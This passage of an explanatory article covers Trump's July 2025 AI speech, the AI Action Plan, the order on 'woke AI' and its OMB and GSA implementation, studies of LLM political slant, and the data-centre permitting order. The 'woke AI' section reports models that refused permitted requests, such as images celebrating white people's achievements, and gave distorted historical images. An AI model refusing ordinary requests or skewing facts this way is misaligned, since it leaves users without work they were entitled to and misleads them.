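# Donald Trump's "Winning the AI Race" speech of 23 July 2025

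## The summit and what Trump said

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) to technology executives, investors and members of his own government at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The speech is popularly known as "Winning the AI Race", after the summit where he gave it. The White House released its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations, on the same day. After speaking for about 54 minutes, Trump signed three executive orders: one to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI, and one to keep what he called "woke" AI out of federal agencies. He also asked for AI developers to be free to learn from copyrighted work without paying for each item, and for a single federal standard to replace state AI laws, but the orders provided neither.

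### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Trump's second-term AI policy began on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, which Joe Biden had issued in October 2023, imposed safety, security and civil-rights requirements on AI systems. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other Biden-era actions.

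Three days later he signed a replacement. He had already revoked Biden's order by then, though some accounts, including AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, credit the second order with the revocation. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to find anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also gave three officials 180 days to write him an action plan. One was the venture capitalist David Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

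An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but American law accepts the practice as part of the office. According to the primer, an order can have the force of law, but only where it rests on a power the president has. It needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke it by signing another, which is how Biden's AI order ended. Order 14179 also contains a standard clause requiring agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and within the money Congress has provided. So Trump could tell agencies which software to buy or which permits to speed up, but he could not rewrite the Copyright Act.

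The Action Plan has even less legal force. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the names of Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 federal policy goals in it. The plan groups them under three "pillars": innovation (15 headings), infrastructure (8), and international diplomacy and security (7). A typical item names an agency and a task, such as having the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) work with other agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that these are proposals, limited to tools the federal government already has. The three orders turned some of them into instructions.

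### The hosts

The launch took the form of a live podcast. According to Fortune (2025), the hosts were *All-In*, a show that Sacks presents with three other technology investors, and the Hill & Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and tech investors. Sacks, who had helped to write the government's plan, sat on stage with his co-hosts and the forum's founders, one of whom, Jacob Helberg, was Trump's nominee for a senior State Department job. They went through the plan and interviewed guests, including Vice President JD Vance.

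The original plan would have tied the two roles more closely. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), Sacks at first planned for *All-In* to host the summit alone, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Two people who knew about the episode told the newspaper that the plan worried officials, so Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to stop *All-In* from being the only host.

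Sacks held ethics waivers for his government work. The law professor Kathleen Clark told Michigan Public (2025) that the waivers were a "sham" because they lacked the objective analysis a real waiver needs, and that they amounted to a promise not to prosecute him for acts that would ordinarily break the criminal conflict-of-interest law. Dozens of his friends in the industry defended him on X after the *Times* investigation. One wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". The praise may be deserved, but it doesn't address Clark's complaint about his investments.

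### The first half-hour

Trump began at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). The timestamps in the two timed transcripts, Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025) and Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, differ by up to half a minute, so any minute mark is approximate.

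Trump hardly mentioned AI for the first sixteen minutes. He opened with a trade deal with Japan, whose promised $550 billion he called a "signing bonus", and went on to tariffs, the Philippines, Indonesia and the American air strikes on Iran. He then thanked Sacks and the other podcasters, the secretaries of the interior, energy and commerce, and Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, whom he called probably the most important man in the room because he issued permits fast. He also thanked Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir.

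While thanking Huang, Trump told a humorous story that was the closest the speech came to antitrust policy. He said that before he had heard of Nvidia or knew who ran it, someone told him it had the whole market, and he wanted to break it up. His advisers replied that a competitor would need at least ten years to catch up even if Huang ran the firm "totally incompetently from now on", so Trump dropped the idea and moved on.

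Trump turned to AI, his prepared subject, at about 16:30 and objected to its name. "I don't like the name artificial anything," he said, calling the technology "pure genius" and saying somebody should rename it. He said America had started the AI race and was going to win it. At about 18:45 he declared that from that day it would be US policy to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". He had already made AI dominance official policy in Order 14179 six months earlier, and his declaration added nothing to it in law.

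He then made the two requests that none of the orders awaiting his signature would fulfil. From about minute 19 he argued that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from. From about minute 21 he called for one federal standard to override the states, and said someone had warned him beforehand that this was unpopular. Both requests came, a little oddly, before he had mentioned the Action Plan, and they were among the most specific he made all evening.

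### "Peril as well as progress"

Trump began discussing AI's dangers a little before minute 24, just after saying that "individual smaller units" were the only thing that could stop American AI. He said that AI, like any breakthrough, had the potential "for peril as well as for progress". He saw its daunting power as "more reason we must ensure it is pioneered first and best", rather than "a reason for retreat from this new frontier".

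The passage lasts under a minute, and Trump named no specific danger in it, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or systems that escape their makers' control. He argued that the technology is powerful and so the country must move fast. This assumes, though he didn't say so, that getting there first reduces the danger, which is plausible for some dangers. A lead helps if the worry is an adversary with a better weapon, or children growing up under the algorithms of hostile countries, an example he had given a few minutes earlier. It helps much less if the worry is the technology itself, because an American model can be just as unpredictable to its developers as a foreign one, and a race gives them less time to study it.

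Trump called AI "a beautiful baby" that politics and "foolish rules" must not stop, but he said the country did want rules, and that they had to be "more brilliant than even the technology itself". He returned to the point twice, asking for "good" and later for "sensible, smart" regulation. The only example he gave was the single federal standard, and he did not say what should be in it. He also seemed not entirely sure how much was at stake. At about minute 26 he said everybody told him AI would dominate every industry. He added, "I don't know if that's true", but said a lot of brilliant people thought so.

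At about 26:45, Trump told the audience that winning would take "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty" in Silicon Valley. He complained that large technology companies had enjoyed American freedom while building factories in China, hiring workers in India and booking profits in Ireland (the transcripts have "slashing profits", probably a slip for "stashing"), and that they had censored their fellow citizens at home. He said those days were over and that he wanted the companies to put America first, adding "that's all we ask". He attached no condition to the request, and the orders he was about to sign offered them faster permits and help with exports.

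### Three pillars, but different ones

At about minute 28, Trump turned to the Action Plan. He said he could see it sitting there and joked about signing it at once and skipping the rest of the speech, but the papers there for him to sign were the three orders. He then listed the "pillars of the strategy", which do not match the pillars in the plan.

| Trump's pillar | Starts at about | Where it sits in the Action Plan |
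|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 28 min | The second pillar |
| Exports of American technology | 40 min | The first heading of the third pillar |
| "Getting rid of woke" | 44 min | Part of one heading, out of 15, in the first pillar |

Trump's version of the plan follows the three executive orders, which makes sense for a signing ceremony, and so leaves out most of the plan's first and longest pillar. He didn't mention its proposals on freely downloadable AI models, scientific datasets or retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI.

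Trump also left out nearly everything in the plan about safety. AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would test the most advanced models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other items would add AI failures to the government's emergency-response playbooks and require institutions with federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Trump came closest to mentioning any of this at about minute 41, when he promised to "maintain necessary protections for our national security". In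 the same sentence he said that the greatest threat of all was to forfeit the race.

Trump had time to mention these items, since he later spent about two minutes on transgender athletes. They would also have fit his theme. America's AI Action Plan concedes that the inner workings of advanced AI are "poorly understood", and justifies the research on the ground that the military cannot fully use systems it cannot predict. Trump could therefore have presented safety as a way of winning without changing his tone. The omission did not change the plan, but anyone who knew the policy only from the speech would have missed that the government had a safety programme.

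Trump spent twelve minutes on the infrastructure pillar and digressed more than he did on the others. For data centres, he discussed immediate tax write-offs for new buildings and equipment, more gas, coal and nuclear power, and a right for companies to build their own power plants. Between these points, he recalled zoning fights in Manhattan, explained a tax deduction for interest on car loans, mocked Barack Obama for flying to Hawaii to play golf, and attacked Biden over the border. He said he had forbidden his staff to say "coal" without "clean, beautiful" before it, and that one official had followed the instruction through a whole speech until it became embarrassing.

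Under the export pillar, Trump attacked Biden's rule limiting chip sales abroad and praised Wiles, who he said "can take out a country with a mere phone call". Under the third pillar, he discussed federal subsidies for chip factories, the order on biased AI, Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, and then women's sport. He returned to AI at about minute 49 with a new accusation, that the Biden administration had wanted to use regulation to confine AI to a few large companies that it could control and censor. By contrast, he called start-ups the industry's real strength, and he then praised OpenAI, Google and Meta by name.

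Trump closed with a list of American inventions from the light bulb to the internet ("What is left? We invented everything") and told the audience that the race had just begun. The signing started at about 53:25 and took a little more than two minutes. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, introduced each order in a few sentences, first the one on permits, then exports, then "woke AI".

### Reactions

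The White House collected industry statements praising the plan, and early reaction outside industry was also mostly favourable. The administration had asked the public for ideas earlier in the year and received more than 10,000 responses. CSET suggested that the plan was well received because it adopted many recommendations from the most prominent respondents. These included support for open models, faster permits and interpretability research. The plan left out immigration, although Google and many others had stressed how much American AI depends on foreign talent.

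Much of the praise for the plan was for parts that Trump left out of his speech. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, singled out the investment in interpretability and control, and thought many of the plan's provisions reflected an emerging bipartisan consensus. It expected two others to cause trouble. The threat to withhold funds from states with "onerous" AI laws could alienate Republicans who care about state autonomy, and the rule that agencies buy only "objective" models could alienate Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also praised the priority given to research on interpretability, control and robustness, according to Blockchain.News. One of the scholars Brookings gathered found the provision on political bias "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document largely about removing regulation. Another, Cameron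 Kerry, thought the export drive would strengthen other countries' desire for AI under their own control.

Civil-society groups objected to the whole plan, put out a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and charged that industry had written the official one. The launch on an investors' podcast gives the charge some support, and so does the consultation, if ideas from prominent companies were among those adopted. The charge is less convincing as an explanation of the whole document, because the DNA-screening requirement and the tighter controls on chipmaking equipment do not obviously benefit the technology companies at the summit. The administration said the plan served workers. In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio called workers "central" to Trump's AI policy and predicted that AI would complement their work rather than replace it. In the speech, Trump promised higher wages for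 electricians, engineers and heating technicians, but he did not mention the plan's proposals for people whose jobs AI might take.

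## The order against "woke AI"

In the speech, Trump promised to rid AI models of what he called "woke Marxist lunacy". He blamed the Biden administration for making diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a guiding principle of AI development, and said the government would now deal only with AI that pursued truth, fairness and "strict impartiality". Executive Order 14319, which he signed a few minutes later, restricts which models federal agencies can buy but doesn't ban any. Companies can still build any model they like and sell it outside the federal government. Agencies may sometimes buy a model with built-in political judgments if the developer is open about them.

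### The incidents behind the order

The Federal Register published the full text of the order as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order defines DEI broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and using concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It then gives three examples of unnamed AI models going wrong.

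In one of the order's examples, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The model was Google's Gemini. Users shared the pictures in February 2024, and Google soon paused Gemini's images of people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The order also mentions a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which matches an answer about Caitlyn Jenner that Gemini gave the same month. In the remaining example, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. Users reported similar refusals from Gemini, but the order attributes this one to "another" model, so it is less clear which model it means.

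At least two of the examples probably came from one product in one month, about seventeen months before Trump signed the order. The examples show that a developer's tuning can make a model wrong about plain facts, so buyers have fair reason to be careful. But two of the three examples concern pictures, and the order's binding rule covers only large language models (LLMs), which it defines as models that generate natural-language responses.

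### Two principles and an exception

Agency heads may buy only LLMs that developers have built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The truth-seeking principle requires LLMs to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and express uncertainty when the reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

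The principle of ideological neutrality requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". DEI is its only example of a dogma. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, with an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see.

The exception allows a model to write a speech in favour of reparations for slavery if a user asks for one, because the user prompted the judgment. It also allows a developer to build in a judgment that nobody asked for, provided that users can readily see it. The order directs OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user types anything. A developer that secretly instructs its model to treat affirmative action as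 just would therefore break the rule, but it would have a good argument that it complies if it published the system prompt. That argument could still fail, because the ban on manipulating responses contains no exception of its own, and disclosure does not excuse a false answer to a factual question.

The word "intentionally" narrows the rule again. A model can pick up a slant from its training text, or from the people who rated its answers, without anyone at the company choosing it. The ban on encoding judgments does not clearly cover such a slant.

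The order's only statement about the private market is that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" there. OMB may make exceptions for national security systems. New contracts for all other systems must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor breaches that term and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The order gives the public no right to sue over a biased answer.

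### Memo M-26-04

OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to explain how agencies should apply the order. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies what to put in their contracts. It repeats both principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI" without explanation. The omission doesn't change the order, since a memo can't amend it, but a contracting officer who read only the memo would see a ban on dogmas of any kind, left or right.

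Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, a document that usually summarises the training process, the known risks and the model's test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

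Large developers already produce most of this for their commercial customers, and none of it shows whether a model is neutral. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as comparisons of the model's answers to matched questions about opposing political positions. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practical, demanding model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

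Merve Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. Agencies must collect documents but need not test anything, and they must revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending one. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists exceptions for national security systems, open-source models and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Vought did ask agencies to check free open-source models before using them, and encouraged them to apply the principles to national security systems where they could.

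Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for employees to report biased outputs. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### Buying a chatbot

Suppose the Department of Labor plans to buy a chatbot to answer the public's questions about wages from a reseller that runs another company's LLM. The department must request the four items in its solicitation, and the reseller will have to get most of them from the developer. Because the public will use the chatbot, the department might also request the system prompt and the results of political bias tests. It should state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that it can later terminate for default.

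A member of the public then asks for the arguments about raising the minimum wage and gets only those in favour. An employee notices and reports the answer through the department's process, and the department passes the complaint to the vendor. The memo contains no test for whether such an answer violates the neutrality principle, so the department has to judge for itself. The vendor could add an instruction to give both sides, point to a published instruction that explains the answer, or deny that there was a breach.

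A vendor would not normally lose its contract over one bad answer. The memo reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct a breach after the agency has identified it, and only then would they owe the decommissioning costs. The reseller could still lose the contract over a system it did not build if it can't change the model and the developer won't.

### GSA's contract clause

Many agencies buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. A standard GSA clause can therefore affect far more purchases than one agency's policy. GSA published its first draft of such a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, five days before the agencies' deadline.

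The draft restored DEI as an example of dogma and left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. Read literally, it would have barred contractors from building in a political judgment even if they disclosed it publicly, which goes further than the order. The draft also gave GSA the right to run its own automated tests at any time, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Other terms went beyond bias, prohibiting foreign AI components, giving the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barring the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's discretionary policies.

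Industry objected strongly, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and GSA extended the comment period to 3 April. On 17 June it issued a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. The new draft dropped the broad licence and the bar on refusals. Jenner & Block noted that only the bias provisions had become stricter. Contractors would have to "ensure" that their models complied, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts".

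GSA received more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that contractors reselling or hosting other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (K. Sophie Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, FedScoop, 2026). Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The software trade group BSA called implementing the principles "infeasible". These companies have an obvious interest in lighter terms, but the complaint about resellers is reasonable.

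GSA conceded most of these points. At the end of September it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a way to depart from its usual purchasing regulation without formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause now requires the contractor to make only "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty, and it no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments.

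| Text | What the vendor must do | Names DEI? | Decommissioning costs after termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14319, July 2025 | Comply with both principles | Yes | Vendor pays |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Yes | Vendor pays reasonable costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | No | Vendor pays, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets |
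| Final GSA clause, autumn 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | No | Vendor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the changes with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought they showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The government kept some strong powers. It can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", suspend its use at any time, and ask the contractor for documents about how it tests for compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, which the clause no longer lists.

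The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November and to follow with formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Order 14319 still requires every new LLM contract to include terms requiring compliance with both principles, but GSA's clause contains a softened version of truth-seeking and very little of neutrality. An agency that wanted to follow the order exactly would probably have to add its own terms.

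### Has any vendor lost a contract?

No vendor appears to have lost a federal contract under Order 14319 by early December 2026. Anthropic temporarily lost federal business that year for a different reason. The dispute was about using its models to surveil Americans or guide autonomous weapons, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 February, GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi, a government AI service, citing Trump's directive and GSA's responsibility under the Action Plan. A federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's products.

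That dispute was over how the government could use a model, whereas Order 14319 is about the content of a model's answers. It still suggests that a vendor has more to fear from a direct presidential instruction than from the order's slower process of complaints and repairs.

### Measuring political slant

To enforce the neutrality principle, an agency would need a way to tell a neutral model from a slanted one. Researchers have tried several methods, and most find that models lean left. In 2025 the AI-testing company Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements, and all of them scored left of centre, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used a less artificial test, comparing models' predicted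 votes with actual parliamentary votes. The models tended toward the left or centre and showed a clear bias against right-conservative parties.

The results depend a good deal on how researchers ask. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Nishan Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores people from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. It varied the language, framing, instructions, order of the options and other features across 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores significantly. A single run with one wording is therefore weak evidence about a model. Both families are also downloadable models from 2025, so their scores are a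 poor guide to the stronger systems that agencies can buy now.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more mixed picture, based on news writing. Researchers asked four models to write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports on political events from centrist outlets, then measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The models differed clearly, but not by much (a Pillai's trace of 0.114, on a scale that here runs from 0 to 2). GPT leaned slightly left of the others, and Gemini, the model behind the order's best-known example, leaned right. This shows that a model's reputation from one incident is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary work, though it doesn't show that Gemini was to the right of the public, because the comparison is relative.

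Together, the studies support the order's premise that many models lean left. They don't show that developers intended this, and the neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally. The studies also don't establish what counts as neutral. A test could define neutrality as the midpoint between two parties, the average voter's view, or whatever the evidence supports, and a model could pass under one definition and fail under another.

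The two principles can also conflict. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI, but social scientists study both. If an official asks a model to summarise research on hiring discrimination, an accurate answer will probably have to mention them. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise. But she objected to "ideological content", which she said "could mean very different things to different people".

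### Free speech and the government as buyer

McSherry also feared that officials could use the phrase as code for refusing to work with companies whose content they dislike. EFF had already joined the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups in a letter objecting to the June draft. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought the final clause still left officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the earlier drafts.

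Defenders of the order can reply that the government, like any buyer, may set its own terms. They can argue that it is not telling anyone what to publish, and that an agency no more censors anyone by rejecting an unreliable chatbot than by rejecting a bad encyclopaedia. The order includes a version of this argument, that the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideology.

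The reply is strong for a chatbot that only federal employees use, but weaker for a model that the developer sells to everyone. In a 2013 case about groups that received federal money to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. That case concerned grants, and courts might treat purchases differently. If they applied the same rule, the government could safely ask for special instructions in its own chatbot, but it would be less clear whether it could ask a company to retrain the model that every customer uses.

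The official texts could lead vendors to adjust a model only for the government or to change it for all their customers. Vought's memo lists customised instructions, added on top of a vendor's standard ones, among the tools that an agency may ask about. A vendor can supply those cheaply without changing the product it sells to others. The order, however, requires models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and GSA's final clause calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" them that way. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that took those words seriously might well change the model for everyone.

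## The orders on data centres and AI exports, and the race with China

In the speech, Trump used the race with China to justify his other two orders, on data centres and AI exports. He said the US was leading China in AI "very substantially", but that China had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the US in Biden's last year. He promised that his administration would add at least as much as China and that every company would have the right to build its own power plant.

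Trump claimed that the United States led China "very substantially" while arguing about copyright, and gave no evidence for it. The strongest models were American in July 2025 and still were in late 2026, but the best Chinese models trailed by months rather than years, so "very substantially" overstates the lead. The American advantage in advanced chips is larger. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the Chinese were "very poor" at making them. China is far ahead in electricity, as Trump conceded.

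### Eleven times as much electricity

Trump seemed surprised by how much electricity the AI industry wanted. Early in the speech he said he had heard the industry needed double what the country produces "for everything", and asked Jensen Huang whether he could do with a little less.

His figure of 11 is somewhat too high, as China added about nine times as much generating capacity as the US in 2024. China added 373 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity that year, according to its State Council, and that was 86% of all the capacity it added, which puts the total at about 430 GW. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The US added 48.6 GW, according to *Solar, battery storage to lead new U.S. generating capacity additions in 2025* (2025), from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency.

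The gap in generating capacity grew in 2025, most of which fell under Trump. China added 543 GW (The Star, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*, 2026), while the US added 53 GW (EIA, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026). American developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026. China's total capacity rose from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 5 February 2026*, 2026) to 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026 (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026), an increase of about 270 GW in ten months.

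| Year | Added in China | Added in the US | China's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 430 GW | 48.6 GW | about 9 |
| 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW | about 10 |
| 2026 | about 270 GW by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the whole year | about 3 |

These multiples are rough. The Chinese totals include small rooftop solar panels, which the American totals leave out. The American totals include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Excluding 15 GW of new batteries, the US added 38 GW in 2025, which raises China's multiple to about 14. The 2026 plan may also fall short. In mid-2025, developers expected to finish 64 GW that year, according to the EIA (2025), but they finished 53 GW.

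Even so, the US falls short of the promise to match China under any reasonable adjustment of the figures. If American developers deliver everything they planned for 2026, they will have added about a third of what China added by October. The ratio of Chinese to American additions looks likely to fall, partly because the US is building more and partly because China has slowed from its record year. Trump has not accepted that the US is behind. When The Wall Street Journal reported that China had more than double America's generating capacity, he called the story "WRONG", according to Fox News, and said that every big AI plant would have its own power station.

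Trump also misdescribed how China got ahead. He said it was building 57 big coal plants and that the US would have to compete with "clean, beautiful coal". The coal plants China is building account for only a small part of its lead in new capacity. Of the 543 GW it added in 2025, 315 GW was solar and 119 GW was wind. A solar farm produces far less electricity over a year than a coal or nuclear plant of the same capacity, so the gap in electricity generated is smaller than the gap in capacity shown in the table, but it's still large.

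American developers are building much the same things. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the capacity they planned for 2026, and gas about 7%. Gearino (2026), in *So Much Solar*, found that solar was well ahead among plants that had opened by August, with batteries second. Renewables and storage should add another 83 GW over the twelve months from September, while fossil-fuel capacity falls, according to Lewis (2026), in *EIA*. Trump's permitting order, however, leaves out wind and solar.

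### What Order 14318 offers

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) is the text of Executive Order 14318. It offers faster permits and possible financial help to "Qualifying Projects". A project must first be one of two things. It can be a Data Center Project, meaning a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load dedicated to AI, or a Covered Component Project, which supplies what such data centres depend on: power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, chips, networking and storage equipment. It must then pass any one of four tests:

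- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it.

The list of power sources names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", meaning plants that can run on demand. The law firm DWT, in its analysis *Watt's Next?*, reads this as excluding intermittent renewables. That is an odd omission for an administration trying to match China's building rate. A developer who puts a solar farm beside a data centre could still get faster treatment for the data centre, and probably for the power lines, but not for the solar farm. DWT also notes that the tax law Trump had signed that month cut credits for the renewable power that many data-centre developers rely on.

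Much of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. A federal permit, a lease on federal land or a large federal loan can trigger such a study, and a full one can take years. The order gave agencies ten days to list their "categorical exclusions", the types of action they had already decided normally have no significant effect, so that other agencies could use them. It also told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new exclusions for Qualifying Projects.

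The order also uses FAST-41, a 2015 law that coordinates federal permits for large infrastructure projects. The council that runs it may list a Qualifying Project as a "transparency project", whose permit timetable is published on a public website. Eligible projects can then become "covered projects", for which the agencies must agree a joint schedule. FAST-41 makes delays visible and easier to challenge, but agencies must still apply the same environmental laws.

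The order also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help by revising its air, water and toxic-waste rules and by finding polluted sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials had to assess ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centres needed their own "nationwide permit", a standing permission for minor damage to wetlands and streams.

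Trump also revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* pointed out that Biden's order was also meant to speed up large data centres by opening federal land to them. Biden wanted developers on that land to bring enough new clean power to cover their own demand. Trump still opened federal land but dropped the clean power provision. He told the audience that Biden "had a plan to lose the AI race", which is hard to reconcile with his reuse of the order's main idea.

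### Two borderline projects

Suppose a developer is building a $1 billion data centre and a federal agency lends it $400 million. The order presumes that federal help worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the agency substantial control over the project. Without that control, the loan is not a "major Federal action", so NEPA does not require an environmental study. A $500 million loan would be exactly half the cost, so the presumption would not apply. Officials would then have to work out how much control the loan gives the agency to decide whether NEPA requires a study.

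The smaller loan doesn't guarantee an exemption from NEPA either. If the same data centre needs a lease on federal land, the lease may require its own study. The 50% threshold also comes from Trump's order, whereas the statute's only test is how much control the agency has. A court could decide that an agency that lends 40% of the cost and can veto the design has enough control for NEPA to apply.

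A data centre that costs $600 million but draws only 60 MW would pass the $500 million test but wouldn't meet the definition of a Data Center Project, which must need more than 100 MW for AI. The $500 million test applies only to projects that already meet one of the order's two definitions. DWT treats the 100 MW figure as part of the definition and the $500 million as a further threshold. Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Aims to Accelerate Development of Data Centers* (2025) also describes qualifying data centres as those that need more than 100 MW. A cabinet secretary couldn't obviously help by designating the project, because the power to designate covers the same two categories. The developer's best hope might be to present the building as one phase of a larger campus.

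On this reading, the load test is redundant for data centres, because every facility that meets the definition has already passed it. Strictly, the spending and security tests are redundant for them too, since any data centre above 100 MW qualifies whatever it costs. The tests matter only for component projects, such as a transformer factory that costs $600 million and uses little power.

### Permits and neighbours

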